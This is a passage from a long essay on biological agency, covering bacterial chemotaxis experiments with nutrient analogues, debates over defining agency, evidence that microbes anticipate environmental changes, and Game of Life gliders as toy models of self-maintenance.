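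The conclusion applies only to steering. The flagella need power, so a cell whose metabolism has stopped will not swim up any gradient, and an experimenter could mistake this for proof that metabolism steers the cell. Such experiments therefore need to give the cell a second energy source that is the same everywhere.

Evolution makes the response to fucose less puzzling. A protein that binds galactose will usually have helped a cell's ancestors find food, and selection can favour it even if it sometimes binds something useless. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, describe similar mismatches in animals. Some insects lay their eggs on panes of glass or car bonnets, apparently because these look like water. Ecologists call such places ecological traps, and a capillary of fucose is the same kind of trap.

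### Bacteria that steer by their energy supply

Adler's result doesn't cover all chemotaxis even in *E. coli*, though it has sometimes been treated as a fact about bacteria in general. The cell takes up glucose through a transport system that attaches a phosphate to the sugar on its way in, and this uptake sends a signal to the chemotaxis machinery. A glucose analogue that is taken up and given a phosphate, but not processed further, can still attract the cell. The protein Aer responds to changes in the chain of reactions by which the cell extracts energy, and helps guide the cell towards suitable levels of oxygen. Later work found that Aer, together with one of the ordinary receptors, also guides *E. coli* in gradients of some substances it oxidises, such as glycerol.

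The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* seems to steer mostly by energy. Alexandre, Greer and Zhulin reported in 2000 that its attraction to most of the chemicals they tested depended on metabolising them and required a working electron transport chain. A mutant lacking one of the enzymes at the end of that chain responded abnormally to both chemicals and oxygen. The species probably shouldn't be dismissed as an oddity, because *E. coli* has an unusually simple chemotaxis system. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues note in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (2011) that most bacteria have several versions of the *E. coli* proteins and correspondingly more complex pathways.

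In 2010, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated a cell with no receptors for its surroundings. The state of its very simple metabolism affected how it moved, and this was enough for it to approach resources and avoid a substance that inhibited its reactions. They meant the model as a proof of concept to challenge the habit of modelling chemotaxis as if metabolism played no part in it. In a 2012 paper, they exposed the simulated cell to a compound that opened a new metabolic pathway. The cell could respond to the compound's value immediately because its movement already depended on how well its metabolism was running. A cell that relied on receptors would first need a new receptor, which could take many generations.

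The designs behave differently when an experimenter replaces a nutrient with an analogue that the cell cannot use. The table is based on the assumptions that the analogue is harmless and that the cell has another, evenly spread source of energy for swimming.

| What steers the cell | Useless analogue of a nutrient | Usable nutrient that no receptor binds | Nutrient whose breakdown the experimenter has blocked |
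|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors (galactose or aspartate in *E. coli*) | Climbs, if the analogue fits the receptor | No response | Climbs |
| An uptake system (glucose in *E. coli*) | Climbs, if the system takes the analogue in | Climbs, if the system takes the nutrient in | Climbs, if the block comes after uptake |
| Energy supply (most nutrients in *Azospirillum*; the 2010 model) | No response | Climbs | No response |

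The analogue has to be harmless, because a toxic one would lower the cell's energy supply. A cell that steers by energy would then swim away from it, which could be mistaken for a receptor's response to a repellent. An experimenter also has to check that the cell gets nothing from the analogue, and that any lack of response isn't due to the analogue failing to bind to the receptor. In a species with both kinds of steering, the two could send the cell in opposite directions, and the result might change as the cell got hungrier.

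None of this shows whether steering benefits the cell. That requires a restricted-action test, such as comparing normal cells with mutants that lack CheY. The mutants swim but don't tumble, so they can't climb chemical gradients. If normal cells outgrow them where food is patchy, but not in a well-stirred flask, then steering helps feed the metabolism. A normal *E. coli* could easily pass that test and still swim into a capillary of fucose. The test would show that metabolism depends on steering, but not that steering depends on metabolism, although the word "foraging" covers both.

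### A definition of agency and a demand for experiments

Some biologists and philosophers think all these cells are literally looking for food and that biology needs a concept for this. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2022), quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, define agency as a living system's capacity "to participate in its own persistence, maintenance, and function" by adjusting its structures and activities to the conditions it meets. They claim that this concept fills gaps in gene-focused explanations, particularly of how traits develop, how offspring inherit them and where new ones come from.

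Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, go further and hold that there is no life without agency. They count metabolism and protein synthesis as agency, as well as behaviour. By that definition, a live bacterium is an agent whichever capillary it swims into, so no living cell could be a counterexample, as with autopoiesis. They contrast their view with a narrower one from the philosopher Álvaro Moreno, who reserves agency for processes that manage a system's relations with its surroundings, depend on its whole organisation and help to maintain that organisation. An experimenter could check whether a given process meets these conditions.

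DiFrisco and Gawne see no empirical evidence that this literature could advance experimental research. One of their arguments concerns the causal claim, often made by advocates of agency, that the organism as a whole regulates its parts. To test this, an experimenter would have to perturb the whole without perturbing any part, which nobody can do. Any actual experiment changes a protein, a temperature or a behaviour, and so studies a mechanism in the ordinary way.

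Their other main argument is that behaviour alone does not establish what the goal is. Multicellular organisms reliably tend towards death from many different starting points, yet nobody thinks death is their goal. If a stem cell fails to differentiate and dies, it is hard to say on what grounds differentiating was its goal and dying was not. The same problem arises for the cell in the fucose gradient. Its goal might be fucose, galactose, food in general, or a rising signal from its receptors, and its path up the gradient fits all four. DiFrisco and Gawne would choose among them by asking what natural selection favoured. But then, they say, "goal-directed" means no more than "adapted", at least in organisms without complex nervous systems.

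The science writer Philip Ball gives the best reply in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error for treating agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation. In his view, agency is a phenomenon like photosynthesis, and biologists should look for its mechanisms. Adaptation is not a complete explanation either, since selection may explain why foxes chase hares but not whether a given fox will bother or which way the hare will turn. Sultan similarly told Quanta Magazine that there is nothing spooky in her proposal, that agency consists of the physical outcomes of natural processes, and that its widespread existence is a testable hypothesis.

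Ball is right that "it evolved" doesn't explain how something works. Both *E. coli* and *Azospirillum* presumably evolved to find food, but only experiments could reveal that they do it differently. His comparison with photosynthesis is weaker, because a botanist can seal a leaf in a chamber, turn on the light and measure how much carbon dioxide disappears, while nobody has an equivalent measurement for agency. Potter, who is sympathetic to the idea, told Quanta Magazine that empirical indicators would be the main way to make agency a scientific concept, which implies that they are still missing.

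DiFrisco and Gawne's argument about wholes also proves less than it seems to. Researchers can test whether a cell's steering depends on its metabolism by blocking the electron transport chain and watching the cell swim, without perturbing the whole cell. The result concerns a relation among parts, which is what organisation means here. DiFrisco and Gawne would probably agree, since they accept as defensible the claim that a cell's parts are arranged so as to keep its metabolism going. In their view, research on such arrangements does not need the word "agency".

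### Agency and plasticity

The philosopher Samir Okasha has a milder doubt. He told Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be just a "fancy synonym" for plasticity, an organism's capacity to develop or behave differently in different conditions. Biologists have long studied plasticity, so if agency means nothing more, the claim that organisms have agency is true but not new.

One answer is that plasticity is broader than agency. A plant that grows stunted in poor soil is plastic, but staying small may not help it. Rosslenbroich and colleagues describe a better candidate for agency. When a cell's membrane begins to harden, the cell adds more phospholipids with unsaturated fatty acids, which keep the membrane fluid. On this view, agency is the part of plasticity that helps keep the organism alive. Okasha could reasonably reply that biologists already call this adaptive plasticity.

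A defender of biological agency can make a better case from the analogue experiments. *E. coli* and *Azospirillum* both change their swimming with conditions, and the change normally helps, so both show adaptive plasticity. But only the energy-steered cell adjusts its behaviour to the current state of its own metabolism, while the receptor-steered cell follows a rule that served its ancestors well. The term "plasticity" doesn't capture this difference. A concept of agency could, but its advocates don't currently agree to define it that way.

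### When talk of goals helps

Bourrat and Barron (2026) try to settle part of this dispute in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* by separating the question of whether a thing is a candidate for having goals from the question of whether it is useful to explain it in terms of goals.

To decide which things are candidates for agency, Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment in which each thing is moved to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment. It passes if it would maintain itself and reproduce there. A human gene fails, because it cannot copy itself without the machinery around it. A skin graft fails unless it connects to a blood supply. A free-living bacterium passes, and so does a hive of honey bees, which beekeepers move routinely. Among the stretches of DNA called retrotransposons, some pass inside a cell because they encode the proteins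 that copy them, while others pass only if their neighbours supply those proteins. Bourrat and Barron accept that the answer therefore depends on the environment chosen, and that this choice is partly arbitrary.

Fire poses an obvious objection to the test, because a burning twig dropped at random in a dry forest will often keep burning and start more fires. Bourrat and Barron know of such cases and exclude them by limiting the test to biology. This is reasonable for working biologists but doesn't help someone who wants to know what sets biology apart. The test was also meant only to pick out candidates. Both *E. coli* and *Azospirillum* pass it, so it does not capture whatever the analogue reveals.

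Their answer about usefulness is more helpful here. A full mechanical account of the heart would fill a book, but for many purposes it is enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood, even though a heart fails the relocation test. Assuming that a structure has a purpose also suggests hypotheses, because an investigator can check whether it has the features that purpose would require. But this shorthand can hide what nobody has yet found out. Biologists once thought that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, which obscured how much the workers collectively control her.

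The description "bacteria swim towards food" illustrates both sides. It is short and usually true, and it suggests an experiment that removes the food value and leaves the rest unchanged. But it wrongly predicts that *E. coli* will not swim towards fucose, an analogue with no food value. DiFrisco and Gawne could object that "chemotaxis is an adaptation for finding food" would have suggested the same experiment. Perhaps it would, but the two descriptions differ slightly. The first is about what would help this cell now and the second is about what helped its ancestors, and these differ when the chemical is a useless analogue.

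### What the agency criteria predict about the analogue

Barandiaran and colleagues' three criteria are more precise than most definitions of agency, so they are a fairer test of the idea. *E. coli* clearly has individuality, and it shows interactional asymmetry by switching its motors to change its relation to its surroundings. The difficult criterion is normativity, which requires that the bacterium make these changes in relation to a norm that comes from its own need to keep itself going.

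On a generous reading, a cell meets this requirement if its swimming normally serves its survival. A cell that climbs a fucose gradient then counts as an agent making a mistake, but it would also count as an agent if it correctly ignored the fucose, so the criterion doesn't predict which it will do. On a strict reading, the cell's present condition has to guide its swimming. *Azospirillum* then qualifies for most nutrients, while *E. coli* qualifies when Aer is guiding it but not when it is following galactose. This distinction is real, but the criterion could not have predicted before the experiment which species would qualify.

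Physiology gave better predictions, and it did not require knowing the cell's goal. A biochemist who knows that the galactose-binding protein also binds fucose can predict that *E. coli* will swim up a fucose gradient and that a mutant without the protein will not. A biochemist who knows that *Azospirillum* responds to changes in electron transport can predict that it will ignore a harmless analogue that it cannot oxidise.

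Some advocates instead value goals for explaining what different species have in common. Two species may reach food by unrelated mechanisms, and a shared goal explains the similarity that a list of molecules would miss. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* makes explanatory indispensability one of two conditions for a scientifically respectable account of agency, and such cases look like promising examples of it. But the species behave alike only when the chemical is food. If the capillary contains an analogue the bacteria can't use, one species swims up the gradient and the other doesn't, and the shared goal cannot account for the difference. Shared selection pressure would also explain the resemblance.

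The concept of agency may deserve some credit for the models. Barandiaran and Di Paolo helped write the three criteria in 2009, and the next year they were working on a simulated cell whose metabolism steers it. They used it to question an assumption that modellers of chemotaxis had held since Adler. Their work is a modest counterexample to the charge that agency has no research program. It is weakened because they produced a simulation, and microbiologists had already found energy-steered bacteria in the laboratory without any theory of agency.

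The 2012 model suggests an experiment that would go beyond Adler's. One could give both *E. coli* and *Azospirillum* the genes to digest a compound that neither can use or detect, then offer them that compound in a capillary. If steering by energy works as in the model, the altered *Azospirillum* should gather at the capillary as soon as it can extract energy from the compound, without a new receptor. *E. coli* should respond weakly or not at all, depending on how much Aer contributes. An advocate of agency would have a reason to try this, but a physiologist who knew the two pathways would make the same prediction.

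## Microbes that prepare for a change before it comes

A bacterium climbing a gradient responds to concentrations it has already met. Some microbes also respond to events that have not happened yet, if another event reliably comes first. Powers's outdoor thermometer works this way, starting the furnace before the rooms cool. *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections* (Brunke and Hube, 2014) describes how anticipation in microbes can look like a response that makes no sense in the cell's present surroundings, such as taking up more iron when iron is plentiful.

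Such a response may be preparation or a mistake. An anticipation test therefore has to show that a cue comes before the harm, that the response to the cue starts before the harm does, that it reduces the damage, and that it disappears once the cue and the harm no longer occur together.

The outdoor thermometer meets all of these except the last. If the owner insulates the house so well that cold weather no longer cools it, the thermometer will still start the furnace at every frost, because nothing adjusts it when the heating is no longer needed. A microbe may stop responding after the cue has appeared a few times without the harm following, or selection may favour mutants that never respond.

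Selection can do this because preparation has a cost. If $p$ is the chance that the harm follows the cue, $b$ is what preparation saves when it does, and $c$ is what preparation costs every time, then preparing pays on average when

$pb > c$

Suppose that preparing reduces a cell's growth by 2% but prevents a 10% loss when the harm comes. Preparing then increases growth on average if the probability $p$ that the harm follows the cue is greater than one in five. If an experimenter repeatedly presents the cue without the harm, $p$ falls to zero and preparing only reduces growth. A response that barely reduces growth could persist for a long time under these conditions, so losing a response is stronger evidence for anticipation than keeping it is against anticipation.

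The experimenter also has to compare cells that received the cue with cells that did not. According to *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in organisms, some organisms in erratic environments switch between responses at random. A few of them will happen to be ready for almost any change.

### Short days and cold water

Day length is a good cue for winter because the shortest day of the year comes about one month before the coldest air temperatures and two months before the coldest water temperatures (Jabbur and Johnson, 2025, *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?*). Plants use day length to time their flowering, and many animals use it to time breeding or hibernation. Until recently, biologists thought that bacteria did not use day length to prepare for the seasons.

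Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024), in *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, tested *Synechococcus elongatus*, a single-celled cyanobacterium that can divide every five or six hours. They kept cells at 30 °C for eight days with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, put them in ice-cold liquid, and later counted how many could still form colonies. Cells given 8-hour days survived at two to three times the rate of the others. About 75% of them were alive after two hours on ice, according to the John Innes Centre's *‘Ice bucket challenge’ reveals that bacteria can anticipate the seasons*.

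Cells from days with 14 or 16 hours of light survived poorly, and survival improved as the days shortened from 12 hours. One short day made no difference, and the full effect took at least four. The population went through about 3.2 generations in that time, so the cells put on ice were roughly the great-granddaughters of those that experienced the first short day.

Cells can protect their membranes from cold by making more desaturated lipids, the adjustment that Rosslenbroich and colleagues gave as an example of agency. Short days led cells to make this change while they were still at a constant 30 °C. The share of these lipids rose about as much as it did in cells that had had 12 hours of light and then spent a day at 20 °C.

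Mutants without the three genes of the daily clock survived at the same rate whatever day length they had experienced. But they still altered their lipids and survived better after a day at 20 °C. The mutation removed the response to day length but not the response to cold, which makes this an unusually clean restricted-action test.

A photosynthetic cell also gets less light in a short day, and that alone might have affected its survival, so Jabbur and colleagues repeated the experiment at half and at double the usual brightness. Dimmer light helped both normal cells and clockless mutants. At every brightness, normal cells from short days did better than those from long days, but day length made no difference to the mutants.

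The experiment meets the first three requirements but not the fourth, which would require pairing long days with cold for many generations to see whether the response weakened or reversed. When Jabbur and colleagues moved cells from short days into constant light or constant darkness, the cells' advantage was no longer statistically significant a day later. This suggests that the effect fades when the short days stop, but it does not show that the response depends on cold following short days. Climate change may provide a similar test, because it is shifting the temperatures that go with each day length. Jabbur and colleagues think that cyanobacteria may evolve fast enough to keep up.

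### Follow-up work on the seasonal response

In 2025, Jabbur and Johnson acknowledged that they had studied only one species and that nobody knew the mechanism. They distinguish a timer, which measures the length of each day, from a counter, which adds up several days. The daily clock is probably the timer. The counter is harder to explain because the count has to persist through cell division. The John Innes Centre reports that Jabbur plans to investigate whether a compound builds up during long nights until it triggers the change.

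*Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock*, a review from July 2026, describes the clock itself as a photoperiod counter that initiates cold responses. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because a cell without a clock would fail the ice test whether the clock counted the days or only measured the length of each day while something else counted them.

Jabbur and Johnson also offer what they call a purely speculative account of how the ability evolved. A primitive photosynthetic cell could have stored energy all day, like sand piling up in an hourglass, and the amount at dusk would have roughly indicated the length of the day. On a cloudy summer day, the cell would have stored less energy and responded as if the day were short. These errors could have favoured cells with a proper clock and a counter unaffected by an occasional dark day. They suggest checking whether bacteria without a self-sustaining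 clock, such as *Rhodobacter*, also respond to day length.

### Warming before a loss of oxygen

The surroundings of *E. coli* can change much faster than the seasons do. When an animal swallows the bacterium, its surroundings first warm to 37 °C and then lose oxygen as it passes into the gut. A bacterium that switched enzymes only after the oxygen ran out would have the wrong ones for a while.

Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, first used a simulation to check that networks of chemical reactions could anticipate events. In one simulated environment, food appeared shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. Random mutation and selection produced a network that activated its food-gathering protein at the right time. When one signal arrived, the network began to make an inactive form of this protein and a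 second protein that blocked its activation. When the signal ended, the blocking protein broke down quickly, and the food-gathering protein became active just as the food arrived. The network had 31 links, of which 11 were essential.

They then grew real *E. coli* in vessels that controlled temperature and oxygen separately. They warmed the bacteria from 25 to 37 °C with plenty of oxygen in the liquid, and measured gene activity across the genome. The bacteria turned down genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up genes for an enzyme that works better when oxygen is scarce. Across all genes, the response to warming correlated at 0.39 with the response to an actual loss of oxygen. The corresponding figure was −0.06 for ultraviolet light and 0.11 for osmotic stress.

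A correlation of 0.39 means that the two responses share about 15% of their variance, so most of what warming does to the cell has little to do with oxygen. Some of the overlap might also arise because warmth and lack of oxygen affect the same enzymes for chemical reasons unrelated to the order of events in an animal.

To rule this out, Tagkopoulos and colleagues reversed the order, so that oxygen arrived 40 minutes after warming and disappeared 40 minutes after cooling. They varied the length of each phase at random so the bacteria could not adapt to a fixed rhythm. After 42 cycles, or fewer than 100 generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase had risen by more than 50%, while growth in the cool, oxygen-free phase had hardly changed. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the responses to warming and to oxygen loss was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved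 one. At 44 minutes, it was 0.39 in the original strain and 0.06 in the evolved one.

This is good evidence that chemistry does not force the two responses to occur together. The evidence that warming helps the bacteria in the natural order is less direct, because it comes mainly from seeing that the response harmed them in the reversed order. A direct test would remove oxygen from warmed and unwarmed bacteria and compare their growth. Some of the extra growth may have come from mutations unrelated to the link.

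Tagkopoulos and colleagues also found that loss of oxygen turned on genes that protect against heat. This fits anticipation less well, because the heat comes first in the natural sequence. They suggest that *E. coli* also uses events that occur together to identify its surroundings. If so, part of the overlap between its responses to heat and low oxygen is a response to being in a gut rather than preparation for entering one.

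### Successive sugars and the stresses of winemaking

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) measured the benefit more directly in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*. *E. coli* passing through the gut usually meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. In their experiments, lactose also turned on genes for digesting maltose, but maltose did not turn on the genes for lactose.

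In the science writer Carl Zimmer's account, bacteria that had first been exposed to lactose grew faster on maltose than bacteria that had fed on maltose alone. Other sugars gave no such advantage, and maltose did not speed up later growth on lactose. Mitchell and colleagues then gave bacteria plenty of lactose but no maltose. After 500 generations, the bacteria had stopped making the maltose proteins in response to lactose.

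The sugar experiment comes closest to meeting all four requirements, if slow growth on an unfamiliar sugar counts as harm. The loss after 500 generations counts as uncoupling only if the evolved bacteria still make the maltose proteins when given maltose itself, because bacteria with broken maltose genes would also fail to turn them on when they met lactose.

Mitchell and colleagues also studied wine yeast, which faces a regular series of stresses as grape juice ferments. When the yeast warms up, it starts activating genes for dealing with the next stage, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *It Pays to Plan Ahead*. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* notes that stresses typical of early fermentation protect domesticated yeast against later ones, but not the reverse.

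Evidence that gut bacteria anticipate changes is still limited. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* (2022), which tested seven food sources, identified only two earlier studies reporting anticipation in *E. coli*.

### The slime mould and the missing cold pulse

In all these experiments the link between cue and response had evolved. In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues reported that the slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell that creeps over damp surfaces, seemed to form such a link within a few hours. They exposed slime moulds to three pulses of cool, dry air at regular intervals of about an hour, and the moulds slowed down during each pulse. They then kept conditions favourable, but many of the moulds still slowed down at about the time a fourth pulse was due.

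The cue here is the time since the last pulse of cold, dry air, and the slime mould slows when the next harmful pulse is due. If the pulses do not return, the slowing fades, which resembles the loss of response needed to meet the fourth requirement. A slime mould that is already creeping slowly when the pulse arrives may lose less water or energy, but the experiment measured speed and not survival, so it does not show whether slowing early is beneficial.

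Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, lists the slime-mould work among the evidence that simple organisms show some degree of intelligence. There is a simpler explanation, similar to one that Saigusa and colleagues modelled. A cell contains many chemical rhythms with different periods. Regular pulses could bring the rhythms that match them into step, and these would stay in step for a cycle or two after the pulses stop. The slime mould may anticipate the pulses in this way. But a swing also keeps time after the last push, so the slowing alone does not show that the mechanism has anything to do with avoiding harm.

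### Three look-alikes

Other processes can put a system in the right state before a harm arrives without any response to a cue that predicts it.

| Look-alike | Why the system seems to prepare | Control that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response to the last change | A slow reaction to one harm is still under way when the next arrives | Give the cue to a system that has not recently met the harm; if the harm is regular, change the interval |
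| Following a trend | Conditions are already getting worse, and the system responds to that | Hold those conditions steady and change only the cue |
| General stress hardening | The cue is itself a mild stress, and any mild stress would protect | Try other stresses as the cue, and reverse the order of cue and harm |

The cyanobacteria could not have been reacting late to an earlier cold spell, because Jabbur and colleagues kept them at 30 °C until putting them on ice. The pulses that harm the slime mould also give it the timing, so the experimenter cannot leave them out. Changing the interval between pulses can show whether the slime mould has adjusted to the rhythm or always slows an hour after a pulse. If the pulses came 40 minutes apart, only a slime mould that has adjusted will slow after 40 minutes.

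Keeping the temperature constant also rules out a response to a cooling trend. Jabbur and colleagues found that a day at 20 °C is enough to make cells hardier, so cyanobacteria collected from a lake in November would survive ice well even if they did not respond to day length. Showing that they had kept up with the falling temperature would not show that they had anticipated it, since the cursor model with two integrators keeps up with a steady ramp without any advance cue.

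*Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* found that yeast can use a low or falling level of its preferred nutrient as a sign that the nutrient will run out. According to *The cognitive cell*, the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starts to build fruiting bodies when nutrients drop, well short of starvation, and stops if they increase again. Whether this is anticipation depends on when we say the harm begins. If a drop in food already slows growth, the bacterium is reacting to existing harm. An experimenter could instead lower the nutrient to a level that is still ample for growth and hold it there. A response at that level would be preparation, because the drop would not yet have harmed the bacterium.

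General stress hardening is the hardest of the three to exclude. *Hormetic Concentrations of Hydrogen Peroxide but Not Ethanol Induce Cross-Adaptation* describes how a mild stress often makes cells more tolerant of different stresses, in organisms from bacteria to humans. A yeast cell that survives alcohol better after being warmed may just have become more tolerant of stress in general. The asymmetry in wine yeast is evidence against this, because general hardening should work in both directions, at least if the two stresses are about equally severe. In the *E. coli* experiments, the low correlations for ultraviolet light and osmotic stress are also evidence against it, as is the finding that other sugars don't prepare the bacteria for maltose.

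Preparation is also easier to identify when the cue is harmless. *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance* reports that glucose makes the yeast *Candida albicans* more resistant to oxidising chemicals, and that this improves its fitness during infection. Glucose is food for the yeast, so it can hardly be acting as a mild stress.

Hardening is still a possible explanation for the cyanobacteria. An 8-hour day followed by 16 hours of darkness is hard on a cell that lives on light, and *The circadian clock and darkness control natural competence in cyanobacteria* reports that *S. elongatus* did not thrive on that schedule. Jabbur and colleagues also found that the genes that became more active in short days overlapped with those that respond to cold or salt. They think the seasonal response evolved from older stress responses.

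The clockless mutants went through the same long nights and gained nothing, which is some evidence against hardening. But hardening might need a working clock. Long days increased the activity of genes for dealing with bright light and heat, which suggests that each day length prepares cells for different conditions and doesn't just make them more or less tough. A stronger test would expose cells from short and long days to heat as well as ice. If short days harden cells in general, short-day cells should survive both better. If the response is specific to winter, they should survive ice better but heat no better, or worse.

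The boundary between hardening and anticipation may not be sharp. Heat shock in several yeasts turns on defences against oxidising chemicals. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* argues that a heat-induced rise in those chemicals is not enough to explain this, because heat also raises their level in *C. albicans* without turning on the defences. It argues that the general stress response probably grew out of many separate anticipatory ones. If so, some hardening consists of old anticipatory responses that have merged, and an experimenter who excludes hardening will discard some real anticipation too.

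### What an agent saves by acting first

Acting before a disturbance can help a system even if it does so only part of the time. In *Intermittent Control Is Not Diluted Control*, Ziegler (2026) simulated an agent that corrects its internal state either before or after each disturbance. The mean corrective effort was 0.063 when the correction came first and 0.071 when the disturbance came first. An agent that spent half its time in each mode should therefore average 0.067, but it needed about half a percent less under each of 13 switching schedules, which were run 1,000 times each. Between 63% and 68% of runs showed this reduction. The gap between the two modes is partly built in, because the program weakens a disturbance whenever the correction comes first. The agent also does not use cues to predict disturbances, and its effort is not a measure of survival. The work is a single-author preprint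 about one model, and Ziegler does not claim that the result is universal.

### Whose prediction is it?

Each *E. coli* cell inherits the association between warmth and a later loss of oxygen rather than learning it. Selection preserved this association over a very long time, so it is reasonable to ask whether the prediction belongs to the cell.

A response that relies on an inherited link can arguably still count as the cell's own self-maintenance. The cell detects the warmth and changes its own enzymes, and if it is on its way into a gut, that same cell benefits. Where the link came from makes no difference, as with a feedforward controller that an engineer tuned years ago. The Weizmann Institute of Science quotes Yitzhak Pilpel, who led the sugar study, comparing his microbes with Pavlov's dogs: "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar."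 Sims would probably agree that an inherited link can serve the organism's own ends, since on his account living things have a concern for their own continued existence from the start.

The other answer is that the cell only carries out a prediction that its lineage made. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell that came before food, and they would stop if the food stopped coming. A single *E. coli* in the reversed environment could not unlearn its response. It turned down its oxygen enzymes at the wrong time in every cycle, and the population improved only because mutants replaced it. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* says that associative learning requires a mechanism in the learner for encoding associations between events. By that standard the *E. coli* lineage is the learner, and the slime mould is the only microbe here that could qualify as an individual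 learner.

The first answer seems more useful for a test of self-maintenance. The test depends on whether the system's activity now counteracts a coming harm, and a cell can do that with an inherited link. Requiring individual learning would also exclude most of what keeps animals alive, including much of how a mammal regulates its temperature. But the second answer reflects a real weakness. A system that cannot revise its predictions will keep preparing for a harm that no longer comes, and the preparation may kill it.

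The cyanobacteria complicate both answers, because a cell's response benefits its descendants rather than the cell itself. The coldest day comes one or two months after the shortest, which is about 25 to 50 generations at the rate of division in the experiment, though cells in a cold lake probably divide more slowly. Jabbur and colleagues therefore argue that selection acts on the lineage. An experimenter who followed single cells through December would record only the drawbacks of changing their membranes, and would have to count their descendants in February to find the benefit.

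## Moving patterns in cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which every cell repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. The grid contains nothing else, so any object in it is a pattern of cell states. Some patterns travel across the grid, and a few of them survive collisions. An experimenter can sometimes list every disturbance that a pattern might meet and test each one, which nobody can do for a bacterium.

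### A block and a glider

The mathematician John Conway devised the best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life, and a column by Gardner (1970) made it famous. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive at the next step, and a live cell with two or three stays alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

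Four live cells in a 2×2 square form a block. Each has three live neighbours and stays alive, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so nothing changes. If an experimenter removes one corner, the three remaining cells have two live neighbours each and survive. The empty corner has three, so it comes alive and completes the block after one step.

A glider has five live cells, which the diagram labels A to E. Dots are dead cells.

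```
.  A  .
.  .  B
C  D  E
```

If nothing disturbs it, the glider passes through three other arrangements and returns to this one after four steps, one cell lower and one cell further right. If the experimenter removes C, A has only one live neighbour, B, and dies. B has three live neighbours, and D and E have two each, so all three survive. The dead cell in the centre has four live neighbours, one too many to come alive, and no other dead cell has three. This leaves B, D and E, which form a block with a missing corner. One step later the block is complete, and it stays where it is.

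Removing any other cell also ends the glider.

| Cell removed | What follows | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six cells in a 3×2 rectangle after two steps | A beehive, which is an unchanging ring of six cells |
| B | Four cells in a T after two steps | Four blinkers, which are rows of three cells that keep flipping between horizontal and vertical |
| C | A block with a missing corner after one step | A block |
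| D | Two cells that touch at a corner after one step | Nothing |
| E | Three cells in a V after one step | Nothing |

The block passes this recovery test and the glider fails it, although the block is the closest equivalent in Life to a passively stable object such as a rock. The block's missing corner returns because the rule turns on any dead cell with exactly three live neighbours. Recovery alone therefore cannot identify self-maintenance. Failure to recover does not rule it out either, since animals maintain themselves and many still die of wounds.

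The result of a test also depends on the type of disturbance. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, counted the single-cell changes that turn common patterns into something else. They found 28 for the block and an average of 32 for the glider. All 28 add a live cell near the block, because the block repairs the loss of any one of its own four cells. For example, adding a live cell that touches only a corner of the block turns it into a five-cell pattern called a boat. Blocks would therefore appear to repair themselves in a test that only removed single cells, but would appear nearly as fragile as gliders in one that only added them.

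Larger patterns usually withstand damage no better than smaller ones. People have built working computers out of Life patterns, but *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* points out that one of these would stop working if almost any of its live cells were switched off.

### Beer's enumeration

Randall Beer has used the glider since 2004 as a toy model of an autopoietic system. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) counts the dead cells immediately around the live ones as part of the glider. The glider depends on these cells being dead as much as on its five live cells being alive, because a live cell among them could disrupt the next step. Under this definition, a glider can take 16 forms, since each of its two basic shapes has four orientations and two mirror images.

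Another 24 cells lie just outside the glider. Each can be live or dead, so the immediate surroundings can disturb the glider in $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) ways. Beer tried all of them on both shapes, with the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether a glider was still there one step later. The disturbances destroyed the glider in 99.57% of cases for one shape and 99.87% for the other, leaving about 72,000 and 22,000 survivable disturbances. After some of these, the glider continues as it would have undisturbed, while after others it changes into a different one of its 16 forms and may leave in a new direction.

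Maturana and Varela used the term "cognitive domain" for the set of interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity. Beer grants that "domain of interactions" would be a more neutral name.

The percentages overstate the risk gliders usually face because they give every arrangement of the 24 cells equal weight. The average arrangement has twelve live cells, which is much denser than most of a Life grid once it has settled down. A glider in an otherwise empty grid lasts forever. To predict how long gliders survive in practice, an experimenter would have to weight each disturbance by how often it occurs, much as lizard researchers have to place their copper models where lizards could go.

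Beer (2015) described the glider's organisation as a network of processes. In each process, the Life rule turns one cell on, turns it off, keeps it on or keeps it off. The outcome helps set the conditions for other processes nearby. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, give the complete network for a glider in any surroundings. It has 352 processes and 5,912 links between them. Thirty-two of the processes depend on others but enable none, because they belong to waste that the glider sheds as it moves.

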